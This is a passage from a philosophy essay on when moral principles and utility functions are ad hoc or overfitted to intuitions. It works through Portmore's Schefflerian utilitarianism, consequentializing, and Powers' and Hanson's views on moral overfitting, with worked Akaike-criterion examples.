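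By Schindler's own definition, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. If the hypothesis sets a number, there has to be a reason for that particular value. Schindler illustrates this with the fact that Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. In Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, each planet moved on a small circle, and astronomers simply stipulated that the centres of these two planets' circles stay on the line between the earth and the sun. Copernicus's system doesn't need this stipulation, because both planets orbit inside the earth's orbit and so can't appear far from the sun. The Neptune hypothesis also passes this test, because Newton's theory gave astronomers a reason to expect an unseen mass near Uranus.

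When we call a hypothesis ad hoc in this sense, we are criticizing the support it has at the time, so it can still be true. Copernicus had to suppose that the stars were much further away than people thought, because otherwise their positions should have seemed to shift as the earth moved. He was right, but this conflicted with accepted beliefs at the time. Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete amounts was also ad hoc, and physicists worked for decades on a theory that would explain it.

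Schindler requires the background theory to have empirical support of its own, because otherwise anyone could invent one to make a hypothesis respectable. Smid notes that the definition covers only rescues from empirical refutation, which leaves out most of philosophy. It can be extended to ethics, but then we need a substitute for empirical support, and people who disagree about morality may not agree on one.

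Lorentz's own view of the contraction hypothesis supports definitions of "ad hoc" based on whether a hypothesis is backed by reasons. In a 1915 letter to Einstein, he wrote that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed an argument for it more. According to that argument, objects should change shape as they move if motion affects the forces between molecules in the way it affects electrical forces. This was an attempt to explain the contraction without any new experiment. It only partly succeeded, because Lorentz had admitted that there was no reason to assume the two kinds of force behave alike. In Smid's terms, he had a diagnosis without adequate backing.

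### Whether it is only a matter of taste

Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concludes that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful because scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense and may withdraw it when later data favour the hypothesis. Schindler replies that scientists can disagree about what is ad hoc because some of them are mistaken. If ad hoc repairs were as good as any others, scientists could patch up any theory indefinitely, and it is hard to see how they could rationally choose between theories.

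Schindler later surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers for *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*. Only 20% of natural scientists, 13% of social scientists and 20% of philosophers thought ad hoc hypotheses were nothing to worry about. Most people in each group would accept them in some cases, such as when there was no alternative or as a temporary measure. This is evidence that researchers regard being ad hoc as a real fault, although Hunt could reply that they may still rely on taste to decide which hypotheses are ad hoc.

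Schindler's own definition, poor fit with what we already know, got less support in the survey, with between 40% and 44% agreeing. About 60% of scientists and 67% of philosophers agreed that a lack of independent support is a mark of an ad hoc hypothesis. Between 51% and 59% of each group agreed about having many free parameters, which are numbers the theory doesn't fix. A popular definition can still be wrong, and the most popular one here has trouble with the case of Neptune. But the result for free parameters is relevant to anyone who builds utility functions, because the weights in those functions are free parameters unless something else fixes them.

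Votsis agrees with Hunt that people's intuitions about the term conflict, and suggests looking for one fault instead. A hypothesis is "monstrous" to the extent that its parts have no bearing on each other, as when a claim about Zeus is joined to one about falling objects. Roughly, the parts have no true consequences in common, the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other, and together they imply nothing new. Votsis admits that the measure can't be used in practice as it stands. It also relies on objective probabilities, such as how often events occur, and it is unclear what those would be for a moral principle.

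### Ten strangers and a drug

We can apply the definitions to a moral theory called Schefflerian utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarianism requires an agent to give away a painkiller whenever it would relieve more pain in other people. Many people think this demands too much. They also think the agent may give the drug away even when keeping it would do more good, which ordinary utilitarianism forbids.

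Portmore's *Consequentialism* describes how the theory allows both judgments. The theory ranks outcomes in two ways, by the utility of everyone except the agent and by an adjusted total in which the agent's utility is multiplied by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative does better on both rankings.

Suppose a drug would relieve either the agent's pain or the equal pain of n strangers, at one unit of utility each:

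- If the agent keeps it, others get 0 and the adjusted total is 10 × 1 = 10.
- If the agent gives it away, others get n and the adjusted total is also n.

Giving the drug away is always better for others, but its adjusted total is higher only when n is greater than 10. The agent may therefore keep the drug from ten strangers but not from eleven. Giving it away is always permissible, since keeping it is never better for others.

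The theory must use both rankings to leave the agent a choice. If only the adjusted total counted, an agent facing nine strangers would have to keep the drug, and if only other people's utility counted, the agent would have to give it away even to one stranger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes two criticisms. The number ten seems arbitrary, and the double ranking seems ad hoc because its sole purpose is to avoid counterintuitive verdicts. To see why these differ, we can ask which numbers would have given the verdicts people wanted.

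In the encyclopedia's example, two strangers could each relieve their pain with one tablet, while the agent needs both tablets. Any weight of 2 or more lets the agent keep them. Portmore's examples also don't determine an exact weight. In one, an agent could die to give eight billion and one people one unit of utility each, but would lose eight billion units. Utilitarianism requires the sacrifice for a net gain of one unit, but any weight that exceeds 1 by at least one eight-billionth makes it optional.

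Another example gives a man called Edouard four options:

| Option | Edouard's utility | Others' utility | Ordinary total | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| 4 | −1 | 20 | 19 | 10 |

Utilitarianism requires option 4. Schefflerian utilitarianism forbids option 2, which is worse than option 1 on both rankings, and permits the rest. These verdicts hold at any weight of 2.5 or more. Below 2.5, option 3 becomes wrong because option 4 is better on both rankings. At a weight of 2, for example, option 3's adjusted total is 17 and option 4's is 18.

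So nobody had to choose ten to get the verdicts they wanted. Portmore uses it as an illustration ("say, ten times"). Ten would be tuned if the designer had wanted to let people keep the drug from ten strangers but not from eleven, since only a weight of at least 10 and less than 11 gives both verdicts. Here, ten is arbitrary but not fitted to anything, like the weight that the foundation's director might pick at random before seeing any projects.

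### Applying the definitions

Popper's definition has to change before we can apply it to moral theories, because we can't test them by experiment. As Smid points out, almost every hypothesis in philosophy would be ad hoc by Popper's standard. The nearest thing to a new prediction is a verdict about a case the designer wasn't trying to fix. If we require new verdicts instead, neither the number ten nor the double ranking is ad hoc, because both have implications for countless further cases. But new verdicts are as easy to add as new testable content. We could get as many as we liked by adding an unrelated rule against cruelty to dogs.

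Neither feature meets Leplin's definition either. No case supports a weight of ten over nine, but the weight applies to every choice between the agent's interests and other people's, so it has uses elsewhere. Portmore shows that the double ranking also allows for supererogatory acts, which go beyond what duty requires. Edouard may choose option 1, so he does more than he has to if he chooses option 3 or 4. Ordinary utilitarianism does not allow for such acts here, since it makes option 4 a duty.

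The number ten is clearly ad hoc on Schindler's definition. Neither utilitarianism nor anything we ordinarily believe about morality gives a reason to count our own utility ten times instead of nine or twenty. The double ranking is harder to assess because Portmore gives reasons for each half of it. Someone alone on a desert island who lets ants bite them is being foolish but isn't doing anything immoral. This suggests that we have no duty to promote our own utility, which supports a ranking that leaves it out. Portmore also argues that each of us has a nonmoral reason to promote our own utility, on top of the moral reason to promote everyone's, which supports a ranking in which our own utility counts extra. Whether the double ranking is ad hoc depends on whether these claims belong to our background beliefs, and a committed utilitarian may reject both.

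Smid's definition gives a similar result. The problem is that utilitarianism demands too much, and Portmore's diagnosis is that it ignores the special reason people have to look after themselves. This explains why the weight should be more than one, but not why it should be ten. There may also be rival diagnoses. Meacham calls theories like this one "dual-maximizing" and describes them as a response both to demanding cases and to altruistic ones, where someone gives up more than others gain. Consent could explain the altruistic cases instead, since people who make a sacrifice have agreed to the loss. If so, leaving the agent's utility out of a ranking would give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

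If there is no exact figure to justify, we can't trust the theory when it distinguishes between ten strangers and eleven. This is a problem for anyone who defends the number by appealing to Smid's proviso, on the grounds that demanding an exact figure may be as unreasonable as asking for the exact number of grains in a heap. Smid mentions a similar defence in mathematics, where Penelope Maddy argues that the axioms of set theory are acceptable because they are simple and powerful, and need no deeper explanation.

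For Hunt, the question would be whether we find the number ugly. Some people may find ten suspiciously round, and others may think a round number is the honest choice for a guess, but the agent can't use either reaction to decide what to do with the drug.

The theory also has consequences its designer may not have intended. Suppose an agent can gain one unit by causing a stranger to lose nine. The adjusted total is 10 − 9 = 1, which is higher than the 0 from doing nothing, so the harmful act is permissible. Portmore also describes a modified version with constraints, such as rules against murder. This version multiplies any loss an agent causes by violating a constraint by 500. If the harm to the stranger violates a constraint, it counts as 4,500 units, so doing nothing is better on both rankings and the harmful act is wrong.

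Most people would agree that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. That is a reason to give such losses extra weight but, as with the number ten, it doesn't justify the particular number chosen, here 500. With that weight, if the agent's own utility isn't at stake, the modified theory forbids one murder to prevent 499 comparable murders and requires it to prevent 501.

### Three reasons to consequentialize

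Robert Nozick criticized consequentializing as gimmicky in 1974. The Footian Procedure is open to this criticism because it copies a theory's verdicts into a ranking of outcomes. But whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* distinguishes three arguments for building one.

Some philosophers adjust the ranking of outcomes in earnest. They find it compelling that we may always bring about the best outcome, but they dislike utilitarianism's verdicts and hope that a better ranking will let them keep the idea without those verdicts. Since they want us to believe the resulting theory, it matters to them whether anything supports the ranking.

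Dreier does not share this worry because he thinks theories with the same verdicts are the same theory in different notation. On this view, the consequentialized theory is no more of a gimmick than the original, and we can use either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view notational consequentializing.

The third purpose is pragmatic. Someone may want to put a theory in a form that works with decision theory, as Lazar does, without believing that the ranking explains why acts are right. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele have built such models and accept that the models misrepresent or obscure the theories' own justifications. They aren't troubled by the charge of gimmickry because they only need the model to give the right verdicts.

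Schroeder points out that the earnest and notational arguments are incompatible. Someone who consequentializes in earnest claims that the new theory is more plausible than the original, which is impossible if they are the same theory. And if a "good" outcome just means one that is worth choosing, it is trivial that we may choose the best one, so that principle can't be a special attraction of consequentialism. A philosopher therefore can't use Dreier's argument to answer the charge of gimmickry and then recommend the new theory as an improvement.

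### Support from special responsibility

Portmore, an earnest consequentializer, uses what he calls the Coherentist Procedure instead of the Footian Procedure. It starts with our judgments about which acts are morally better and our judgments about which outcomes the agent should prefer. It assumes that one act is better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. Where the two sets of judgments conflict, we revise either or both until they fit with each other and with our other beliefs, a state known as reflective equilibrium.

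This is more than copying only if some of our judgments about outcomes don't simply repeat our verdicts about acts. In the encyclopedia's example, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. I may think that Sergio ought to save the larger group, but also that I ought to prefer that he saves my child. My judgment about what to prefer clearly doesn't come from my judgment about what he should do.

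Using the procedure can also mean giving up some of a theory's verdicts. Suppose a theory implies that I ought to turn my daughter in to the police, but I am convinced that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. I then have to give up either the verdict or the preference. I could never face this choice under the Footian Procedure, because it derives the ranking of outcomes from the verdict.

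Portmore's defence of agent-relative rankings depends on special responsibility. Abe should rank his own broken promise below two broken promises by Bert and Carl because he is responsible for his own acts in a way that he isn't responsible for theirs. He should also blame himself more for breaking one promise than for letting the other two men break theirs. Bernard Williams argued for this kind of responsibility though he wasn't a consequentialist, so people can accept it without wanting to save consequentialism. This responsibility gives us a reason for the ranking besides the verdict about Abe, and it explains what went wrong when we simply counted broken promises.

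This is a good answer to Nozick, but it doesn't obviously cover the case where Abe can avoid breaking two promises next month by breaking one today. Abe is responsible for all three, so his special responsibility gives no reason to rank today's broken promise as worse than the other two. An earnest consequentializer who wants to forbid breaking it needs another argument, and philosophers still disagree about whether there is a good one. Responsibility also doesn't determine how much worse Abe's own broken promise is, so it gives no reason to set his penalty at 15 instead of 25.

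Schroeder raises a further difficulty about the rankings. If a theory forbids me to lie even to prevent many later lies, its consequentialized version has to rank my lie now as many times worse than other people's lies, or even my own future ones, and infinitely worse if the ban is absolute. Some people will find this much harder to believe than the original ban. The Coherentist Procedure allows them to revise the ban or the ranking, but if they are confident in their judgments about both, they can reject the assumption that connects acts to outcomes. Portmore argues for that assumption, but Schroeder thinks his arguments depend largely on intuitions that other philosophers don't share.

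### Whether wrongness explains badness

E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 raised an objection that would apply even if the ranking were completely plausible. They granted that broken promises may be bad, but held that we should think so only because it is wrong to break a promise. If they are right, a consequentialist who explains the wrongness by the badness has the order of explanation backwards.

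Suppose the only reason we can give for ranking an outcome with a broken promise low is that breaking promises is wrong. Then the ranking has no independent support, because it rests on the verdict it was supposed to explain.

Portmore replies that it is non-consequentialists who have the order backwards. In his view, whether an act is right depends on our reasons for doing it, and those reasons depend on our reasons for preferring its outcome. One argument for this is that whenever we act intentionally, we aim to make the world go a certain way, even if we only aim to go for a run. If so, it would be natural for our reasons to act to come from our reasons to want the world to go that way. Paul Hurley, among others, finds this picture of action unconvincing.

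Christopher Howard has a related objection. Suppose the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Most people who think you must not kill the sixth would explain this by that person's value. Howard argues that a consequentialist has to explain it by your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which seems self-indulgent.

The consequentialist can answer that both explanations belong to one chain. The sixth person deserves respect, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use them as a mere means, and it is wrong to kill them because you ought to prefer that outcome.

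I think this reply answers the claim that the consequentialist must leave the victim out of the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether killing is wrong because you ought to prefer not to kill. Kantians can accept that you ought to have this preference and still hold that respect for the victim explains the wrongness directly. To answer the charge of gimmickry, however, the consequentialist needs only a reason for the ranking that doesn't already assume the act is wrong. Respect for the victim may provide one, as long as we can say what respect requires us to prefer without first deciding whether killing is wrong.

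### A usable test

Independent support is still a usable test despite these disputes, as long as we don't confuse it with independent evidence. Before anyone saw Neptune, the only evidence for it was the orbit of Uranus, but Newton's theory gave a reason to expect a planet there. More cases of the same kind add little support, as the parapsychologist's failed demonstrations showed. We should therefore ask whether someone who doubted the moral verdict could still see a reason for the feature of the utility function that produces it.

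We need to ask separately whether each feature of the utility function is ad hoc, including its form and every number in it, because a good reason for one feature can make the others look better justified than they are. Then we can vary each number across the range that its reason allows. That reason supports only the verdicts that stay the same across the whole range.

In the drug case, Portmore's reason for favouring ourselves supports a weight above 1, but not any particular one. With a weight of 1.5, the agent may keep the drug if a stranger's pain is slightly worse than their own, but has to give it up for two strangers in equal pain. So even the verdict about two strangers depends partly on our intuition about that case, and the line between ten and eleven strangers has no support.

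The same check applies to the foundation's director. With equal weights, project C came first only if its bonus for local control was more than 0.65. Suppose the director defends the bonus by pointing to a dozen earlier grants that make sense with any bonus between 0.4 and 2. Those grants are a reason to count local control, but they don't yet justify funding C, because project A still wins at 0.4. If the earlier grants make sense only with a bonus between 0.8 and 2, C wins across the whole range, even if the director didn't think of local control until after seeing A come first.

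## Fitting principles too closely to moral intuitions

So far we have mostly taken the desired verdicts as given and asked what else supports the function that produces them. But everyone probably holds some moral verdicts that are wrong. If a designer keeps adding clauses until the function matches every verdict, the function will overfit, as statisticians call it: it will match the mistaken verdicts too, and may then give worse answers in new cases.

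### A curve through noisy points

Suppose a spring stretches by one centimetre for each weight we hang on it. We don't know this, so we measure the stretch with one, two, three and four weights. We get 1, 2, 4 and 4 centimetres, because we misread the ruler the third time.

The best-fitting straight line gives 1.1 centimetres of stretch per weight, and it misses every point by a little. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four points exactly. With five weights, the true stretch is 5 centimetres. The line predicts 5.5, while the cubic predicts −1, which would make the spring shorter than it was with no weights.

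The line also helps us find the mistake. It misses the third measurement by 0.7 centimetres and the others by at most 0.4, so we have a reason to repeat the third one. The cubic gives us no such reason because it fits every measurement exactly.

Williamson (2023) describes the general pattern in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*. For any n points on a graph like this, some polynomial with n adjustable numbers passes through all of them. New measurements will almost certainly miss that curve. A longer polynomial can fit the old and new points together, but it will usually behave quite differently from the old one everywhere else. Repeating the process doesn't bring us closer to the truth, and the curves may swing more and more wildly.

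Scientists call the adjustable numbers degrees of freedom, and they try to keep them few even if the fit is looser. The count is only a rough guide. A wave with three adjustable numbers can fit the same data as a cubic with four, but it would be bizarre to prefer the wave without some reason to expect waves. Williamson draws a vaguer lesson, that if we make it easy to fit any data, we will get no warning when the data are wrong.

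An exact fit isn't always harmful. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. The problem with our cubic is its prediction for five weights.

Williamson thinks philosophers often overfit. Many once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier pointed out in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck, as when someone reads the right time off a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. Others added conditions to rule out such cases, critics found counterexamples to the new definitions, and the definitions kept growing. Even if each verdict about a thought experiment is probably right, it would be rash to assume that they all are. If 20 verdicts each have a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%.

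Adding a parameter can still be justified. Williamson's own example is Saul Kripke, who transformed the logic of possibility and necessity between 1959 and 1963 by adding a parameter for possible worlds.

### Why a successful prediction can count for more

The risk of overfitting may explain why people are more impressed by a theory that predicts a result than by one built to match it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes an example from Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she builds hers. Both theories fit all the data, so is there any reason to trust Penny's more?

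Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, answer that it depends on what else we know. How Penny and Annie found their theories makes no difference if the theories are the same, or if we can inspect both and measure how well each balances fit against complexity. But if we can't see the theories, or don't know how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the first part of the data, because an overfitted theory would probably have missed the rest. Annie could have achieved her match by overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodating data is a bad method only when people don't guard against overfitting.

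The same goes for utility functions. If a foundation publishes its whole utility function, critics can count the clauses and ask what each one is for, so knowing when the director added them tells them little more. But if it publishes only its ranking of projects, the timing of those additions is some of the best evidence critics have about whether the function was tuned to reach a desired conclusion.

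However, Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated if the theory came after them. A moral philosopher who has defended a principle for years may, without any dishonesty, find its verdict on a new case plausible for that reason. A correct prediction in ethics is therefore more impressive when the judgment confirming it comes from someone with no stake in the principle.

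### Moral models

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies these ideas to ethics. Most moral philosophers hope to find moral laws, which hold without exception and make acts right or wrong. Powers argues that many of them are also building models, whether or not they call them that. A moral model predicts which acts are right from a description of the situation, but it doesn't make them right. It can be useful even if it is partly false. The Standard Model in physics, for example, leaves some phenomena unexplained but predicted the Higgs boson.

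Suppose I believe the right act is the one that actually has the best results. I can't see the future, so I use the rule "choose the act with the best foreseeable results". On this view, the rule isn't the moral law, because an unlucky accident can make the act it picks the wrong one. But it usually picks the right act, so it is a good model.

Each data point for a moral model pairs a case with a verdict. In one well-known case, a doctor could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most of us are sure this would be wrong, and we reject or revise any model that implies otherwise. Powers doesn't object to that. The problem is adjusting a model to match every verdict we happen to hold.

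Powers illustrates this with Kant's principle of treating humanity as an end. The principle applies to all persons, so it seems to condemn a marriage in which one partner rules the other. Yet Kant accepted the "superiority of the husband to the wife", as most people around him did. We could make his principle agree with them by adding a clause that places husbands above wives. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned in this way, but uses the resulting model to show four faults of overfitting:

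- It encourages ad hoc additions. Nothing in a principle about persons supports a special clause for husbands.
- A model that can fit anything tells us little. The clause makes a custom look like a moral connection between being a husband and having authority.
- The model predicts badly. The same clause implies that inequality in income, public life and reproduction is acceptable too.
- It doesn't help us find bad data. The original principle conflicts with the accepted view of marriage, which might have led someone to question that view. Adding the clause removes the conflict.

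I think the example is more convincing on the last point than on the one about prediction. People who accepted unequal marriages in Kant's time would mostly have accepted inequality in income and public life too, so the model would have passed if Kant had tested it against their verdicts. Unlike our misread ruler, which spoiled one measurement, a prejudice distorts many verdicts in the same direction, so a clause that copies it will keep predicting other people's verdicts correctly. Powers grants that overfitting isn't the only thing wrong with the model.

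### Choosing which cases to fit

Powers is more worried about current practice, especially the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may divert it, but most think it would be wrong to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

Many principles fit this pair of verdicts. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* mentions four explanations of why pushing the man is wrong: it uses him as a means, it initiates a harm, it is a physical assault, or the harm comes earlier in the causal chain than the good it brings about. To choose between them, philosophers invent more cases, then revise their principles to fit those too. Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm, many with their own variations.

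Statisticians have ways to guard against overfitting, but Powers doubts that they will help much in ethics. One is to hold back part of the data and test the finished model on it, but it is unclear which moral cases to hold back, or whether we have enough good ones to spare any. Another is to check whether a model disagrees with most others. But moral models agree about easy cases such as ordinary promises, and in hard cases the majority may well be wrong. Powers would also choose the simpler of two models that are otherwise equally good, though it is hard to tell when two moral models are equally good.

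The remaining option is to be selective about the data. Telling people to use only correct verdicts doesn't help, since they already try to. Powers instead proposes giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. Gettier's cases meet these requirements. Groups of undergraduates can nearly always make up good ones within five minutes, because they only have to combine a bit of bad luck that would make a reasonable belief false with a bit of good luck that makes it true after all.

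The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the side track and footbridge cases. Powers doubts that it generates Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor is heading for the same five people as the trolley. If we divert the trolley, it will hit one person, whose body will stop the tractor. In a second version, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor. Powers suggests that if a model produces a strange result here, perhaps we should conclude that we were wrong to apply it to tractors, rather than change the model.

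One objection to this is that both tractor cases are situations in which someone can harm one person to save many, so it is unclear why they need a longer rule than the footbridge case does. Another is that the two cases are useful as a pair. They differ only in whether the victim's body helps save the others, so comparing them tests the idea that it is wrong to use people as a means, much as a controlled experiment would. Powers accepts that some cases like these may be very important for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and doesn't say how complex a rule for generating cases can be.

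People can also make a utility function fit their moral intuitions by choosing which cases to test it against, without changing the function itself. Suppose the foundation's director defends the bonus for local control by citing a dozen earlier grants, after excluding three others as too unusual. The defence is fair only if the rule that excludes those three would also exclude equally unusual grants that support the bonus.

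### Noisier intuitions and simpler principles

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compares moral theorizing to fitting a curve to data, with intuitions about cases as the points and principles as the curve. The more error we expect in the intuitions, the simpler the curve should be, because large errors make it hard to tell a real bend from one caused by mistaken intuitions.

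We can work through an example with the Akaike information criterion, a formula for comparing models. It estimates how well a model will predict new data by combining its fit to the existing data with a penalty for each parameter:

score = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data if the model is correct, with the parameters set to fit best. A lower score is better.

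Suppose we have yes-or-no verdicts on 20 cases, and a rule with 2 parameters matches 17 of them. We could make the rule match all 20 by including three exceptions, each adding one parameter. Let r be the error rate, the chance that any given verdict is wrong. If a rule is correct, each verdict matches it with probability 1 − r and conflicts with probability r. The probability of these verdicts is then (1 − r)¹⁷ × r³ for the plain rule and (1 − r)²⁰ for the rule with exceptions.

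With an error rate of 10%, the scores are:

- Plain rule: 2 × 2 − 2(17 ln 0.9 + 3 ln 0.1) = 4 + 17.4 = 21.4
- Three exceptions: 2 × 5 − 2(20 ln 0.9) = 10 + 4.2 = 14.2

The exceptions are worth having, because three conflicts in 20 are more than we would expect if the plain rule were right. If the error rate is instead 30%, the plain rule has the lower score, 23.4 against 24.3 for the rule with exceptions, so we should keep it and suspect the three verdicts.

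Each exception adds 2 to the score for the extra parameter. It also turns a conflict into a match, which multiplies L by (1 − r)/r and so lowers the score by 2 ln((1 − r)/r). These changes cancel out when ln((1 − r)/r) = 1, so (1 − r)/r is about 2.718 and r is about 0.27. An exception therefore improves the score when the error rate is below about 27% and worsens it when the rate is higher.

An exception is easier to justify when it deals with several cases at once. For example, one new parameter might account for all three conflicts because they all involve a promise.

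| Error rate | Plain rule | Three separate exceptions | One exception covering all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.4 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| 30% | 23.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |

The single exception improves on the plain rule at any error rate up to about 42%.

This is only an illustration, because Akaike's criterion was designed for models with adjustable numbers, not lists of exceptions. Counting an exception as one parameter probably understates our freedom, since we choose which of the 20 cases to exempt after seeing which verdicts conflict with the rule. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue in *Bayes not Bust!* that the criterion is inadequate for many statistical problems, and they prefer to measure simplicity by the length of the message needed to state a theory and the data. If stating an exception means naming one of 20 cases, it adds ln 20, or about 3, to that length, compared with the equivalent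 of 1 under Akaike's criterion. The break-even error rate then falls to about 5%, so the exceptions are no longer justified even at 10%. On both methods, an exception is harder to justify when the verdicts are noisier.

### Where the error rate comes from

We can't work out the error rate from how well the rule fits. If we tried, a rule that matched all 20 verdicts would imply an error rate of zero, and its exceptions would seem worth adding however unreliable the verdicts were. We have to estimate the rate another way, which gives a designer one more number to tune. The designer can justify keeping the exceptions by calling moral intuitions reliable, or dropping them by calling intuitions noisy.

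Some evidence suggests that moral intuitions are noisy. Zhao mentions that people tend to consider a policy safe if they hear it has a 90% chance of success and risky if they hear it has a 10% chance of failure. If rewording a set of cases reversed 40% of people's verdicts, at least 20% of all the verdicts across both wordings would be wrong, since two opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. Hanson similarly argues in the Overcoming Bias post *Minimal Morality* that our intuitions are very noisy, citing framing effects and disagreement within and between cultures.

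Hanson concludes that we should trust only the simplest pattern in our moral intuitions, which is that it is usually fine for people to do what they want if nobody else cares. Hanson's examples are acts like picking up a dropped pencil. From this pattern, Hanson moves to economic efficiency as the measure of a good outcome. A reader objected that nobody has moral intuitions about pencils, so these cases are poor evidence for a moral principle.

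Noise alone also doesn't justify favoring simplicity as strongly as Hanson does, because a principle can be too simple for the evidence. Suppose a rule with only 1 parameter matches 12 of our 20 verdicts. At an error rate of 30% it scores 29.8, well behind both the plain rule and the rule with exceptions. It beats the plain rule only if the error rate is above 45%, when our verdicts are little better than coin tosses.

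The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which matters for Kant's case. A clause placing husbands above wives would have matched the common verdicts on marriage, income and public life, so its one extra parameter would have been as easy to justify as the one for the promise exception. Preferring simple principles protects us against scattered mistakes, but not against a shared prejudice that is simple to state.

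Hanson's 2002 article offers some help with shared errors by identifying two common reasons to distrust even a strong intuition: it arose from an accident of history, or it favours ourselves or our group in a way we don't notice. One of Hanson's examples is the slaveholder who believes slaves need protection from freedom. If our intuitions about a whole area show these signs, we can fit our principles to cases outside that area and then apply them inside it. For Kant this would mean ignoring the accepted views about husbands and wives, fitting the principle to other dealings between people, and then asking what it implies about marriage.

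Hanson focuses on health care, arguing that people evolved to care for the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies, and that we should therefore judge health policy by principles we trust elsewhere. This evolutionary story is speculative, as Hanson partly acknowledges by saying that no account of how such care originated is widely accepted. Anyone can tell a story about why their opponents' intuitions are unreliable, so we need a standard for judging these stories. Williamson suggests one when discussing people who might defend the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by dismissing Gettier's cases as illusions. They would have to say which mental shortcut misleads us, give independent evidence that we use it, and show that it produces the verdict in question. They would also have to explain why "knowledge" still has that definition when we so often use the word differently.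 The first three demands apply equally to anyone who dismisses a moral verdict as noise.

### Whether simplicity is a reason to believe a principle

Portmore, whose theory counted the agent's own utility ten times, denies that simplicity is itself a virtue. According to *Moral Theory* (2023), the first chapter of a book Portmore is writing, the only explanatory virtues are modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. But Portmore also holds that a theory should neither overfit nor underfit the data.

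These positions are compatible. Three separate exceptions don't unify anything, and if the verdicts behind them are mistaken, they will lead to worse predictions. Portmore can therefore object to them without mentioning simplicity. *Model Selection*, a chapter on Akaike's criterion, similarly argues that there is no universal principle in favour of simple theories, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. In our example, that fact was the error rate, and when it changed from 30% to 10%, the simpler rule did worse. Someone who believes that human values are irreducibly complex can accept the whole calculation and still expect many exceptions to improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

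A more serious problem is that we can't check moral predictions against the facts, as we can check a forecast of cloud by looking at the sky. Powers raises this difficulty and sets aside the question of how we could ever compare a moral model with the moral facts. We can compare the model with further intuitions, but then a good score shows only that it predicts what people will think, including their shared mistakes. A writer in Daily Nous' *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness* goes further and asks what it could even mean to speak of moral data. Williamson's use of the word may help. He treats a verdict on a thought experiment as like an attempted measurement, so it can be data and still be false, but this assumes that there are moral facts to measure.

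Zhao argues that the case for simplicity depends on the same assumption. Suppose we believe that ten kinds of act are wrong, including injuring people and breaking promises. One hypothesis is that there are ten unconnected duties, which allows any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of wrong and permissible acts. The rival hypothesis is that one feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. If there are 20 candidates for this feature, it allows only 20 combinations. The combination we believe in is therefore about 50 times as probable on the second hypothesis, so we should favour that one unless the first was about 50 times as plausible to begin with.

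A pluralist such as Ross can reply that the 1,024 combinations were never equally likely, because it was always obvious that injuring people is wrong. Zhao allows for this. How readily we should give up intuitions for a simple theory depends on how plausible we found simple theories beforehand and how much we trust the intuitions. Ross considered the basic duties self-evident and arrived at a long list of them. Michael Huemer, who thinks many intuitions come from bias or framing, is much more willing to revise them.

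But the whole argument is about which hypothesis is more likely to be true, so Zhao asks what could justify preferring simple theories if there are no moral truths, except in the thin sense in which calling a claim true just repeats it. This problem arises for people who think that moral claims only express attitudes, or that they are all untrue. It doesn't arise for people who think that moral truths exist but depend on our attitudes, because a simple theory could still be more likely to describe those truths correctly.

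Zhao considers three other justifications and rejects them. Simple theories might be easier to use, but most people make everyday moral judgments without effort, while a utilitarian would find it very hard to calculate the consequences of every option. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's work suggests that it might be unfair to draw distinctions we can't explain. But most of us see nothing wrong with drawing an unexplained line between killing someone and letting them die, and even Kagan's explanations have to stop somewhere. Finally, some people just like unified principles, but it would be high-handed to condemn others on the basis of a taste they don't share.

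If Zhao is right, a designer who wants a simple utility function to overrule many of our intuitions has to claim that those intuitions are poor evidence about something. A designer who denies that there are moral truths can't make that claim, and has little reason to give up a verdict that people still hold after careful thought. Such a designer can still overfit, in a more modest way, by fitting the function to verdicts that people gave only because they were tired or because of how the question was phrased. The function will then predict poorly what the same people would say about the next case.

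## Revising principles and judgments together

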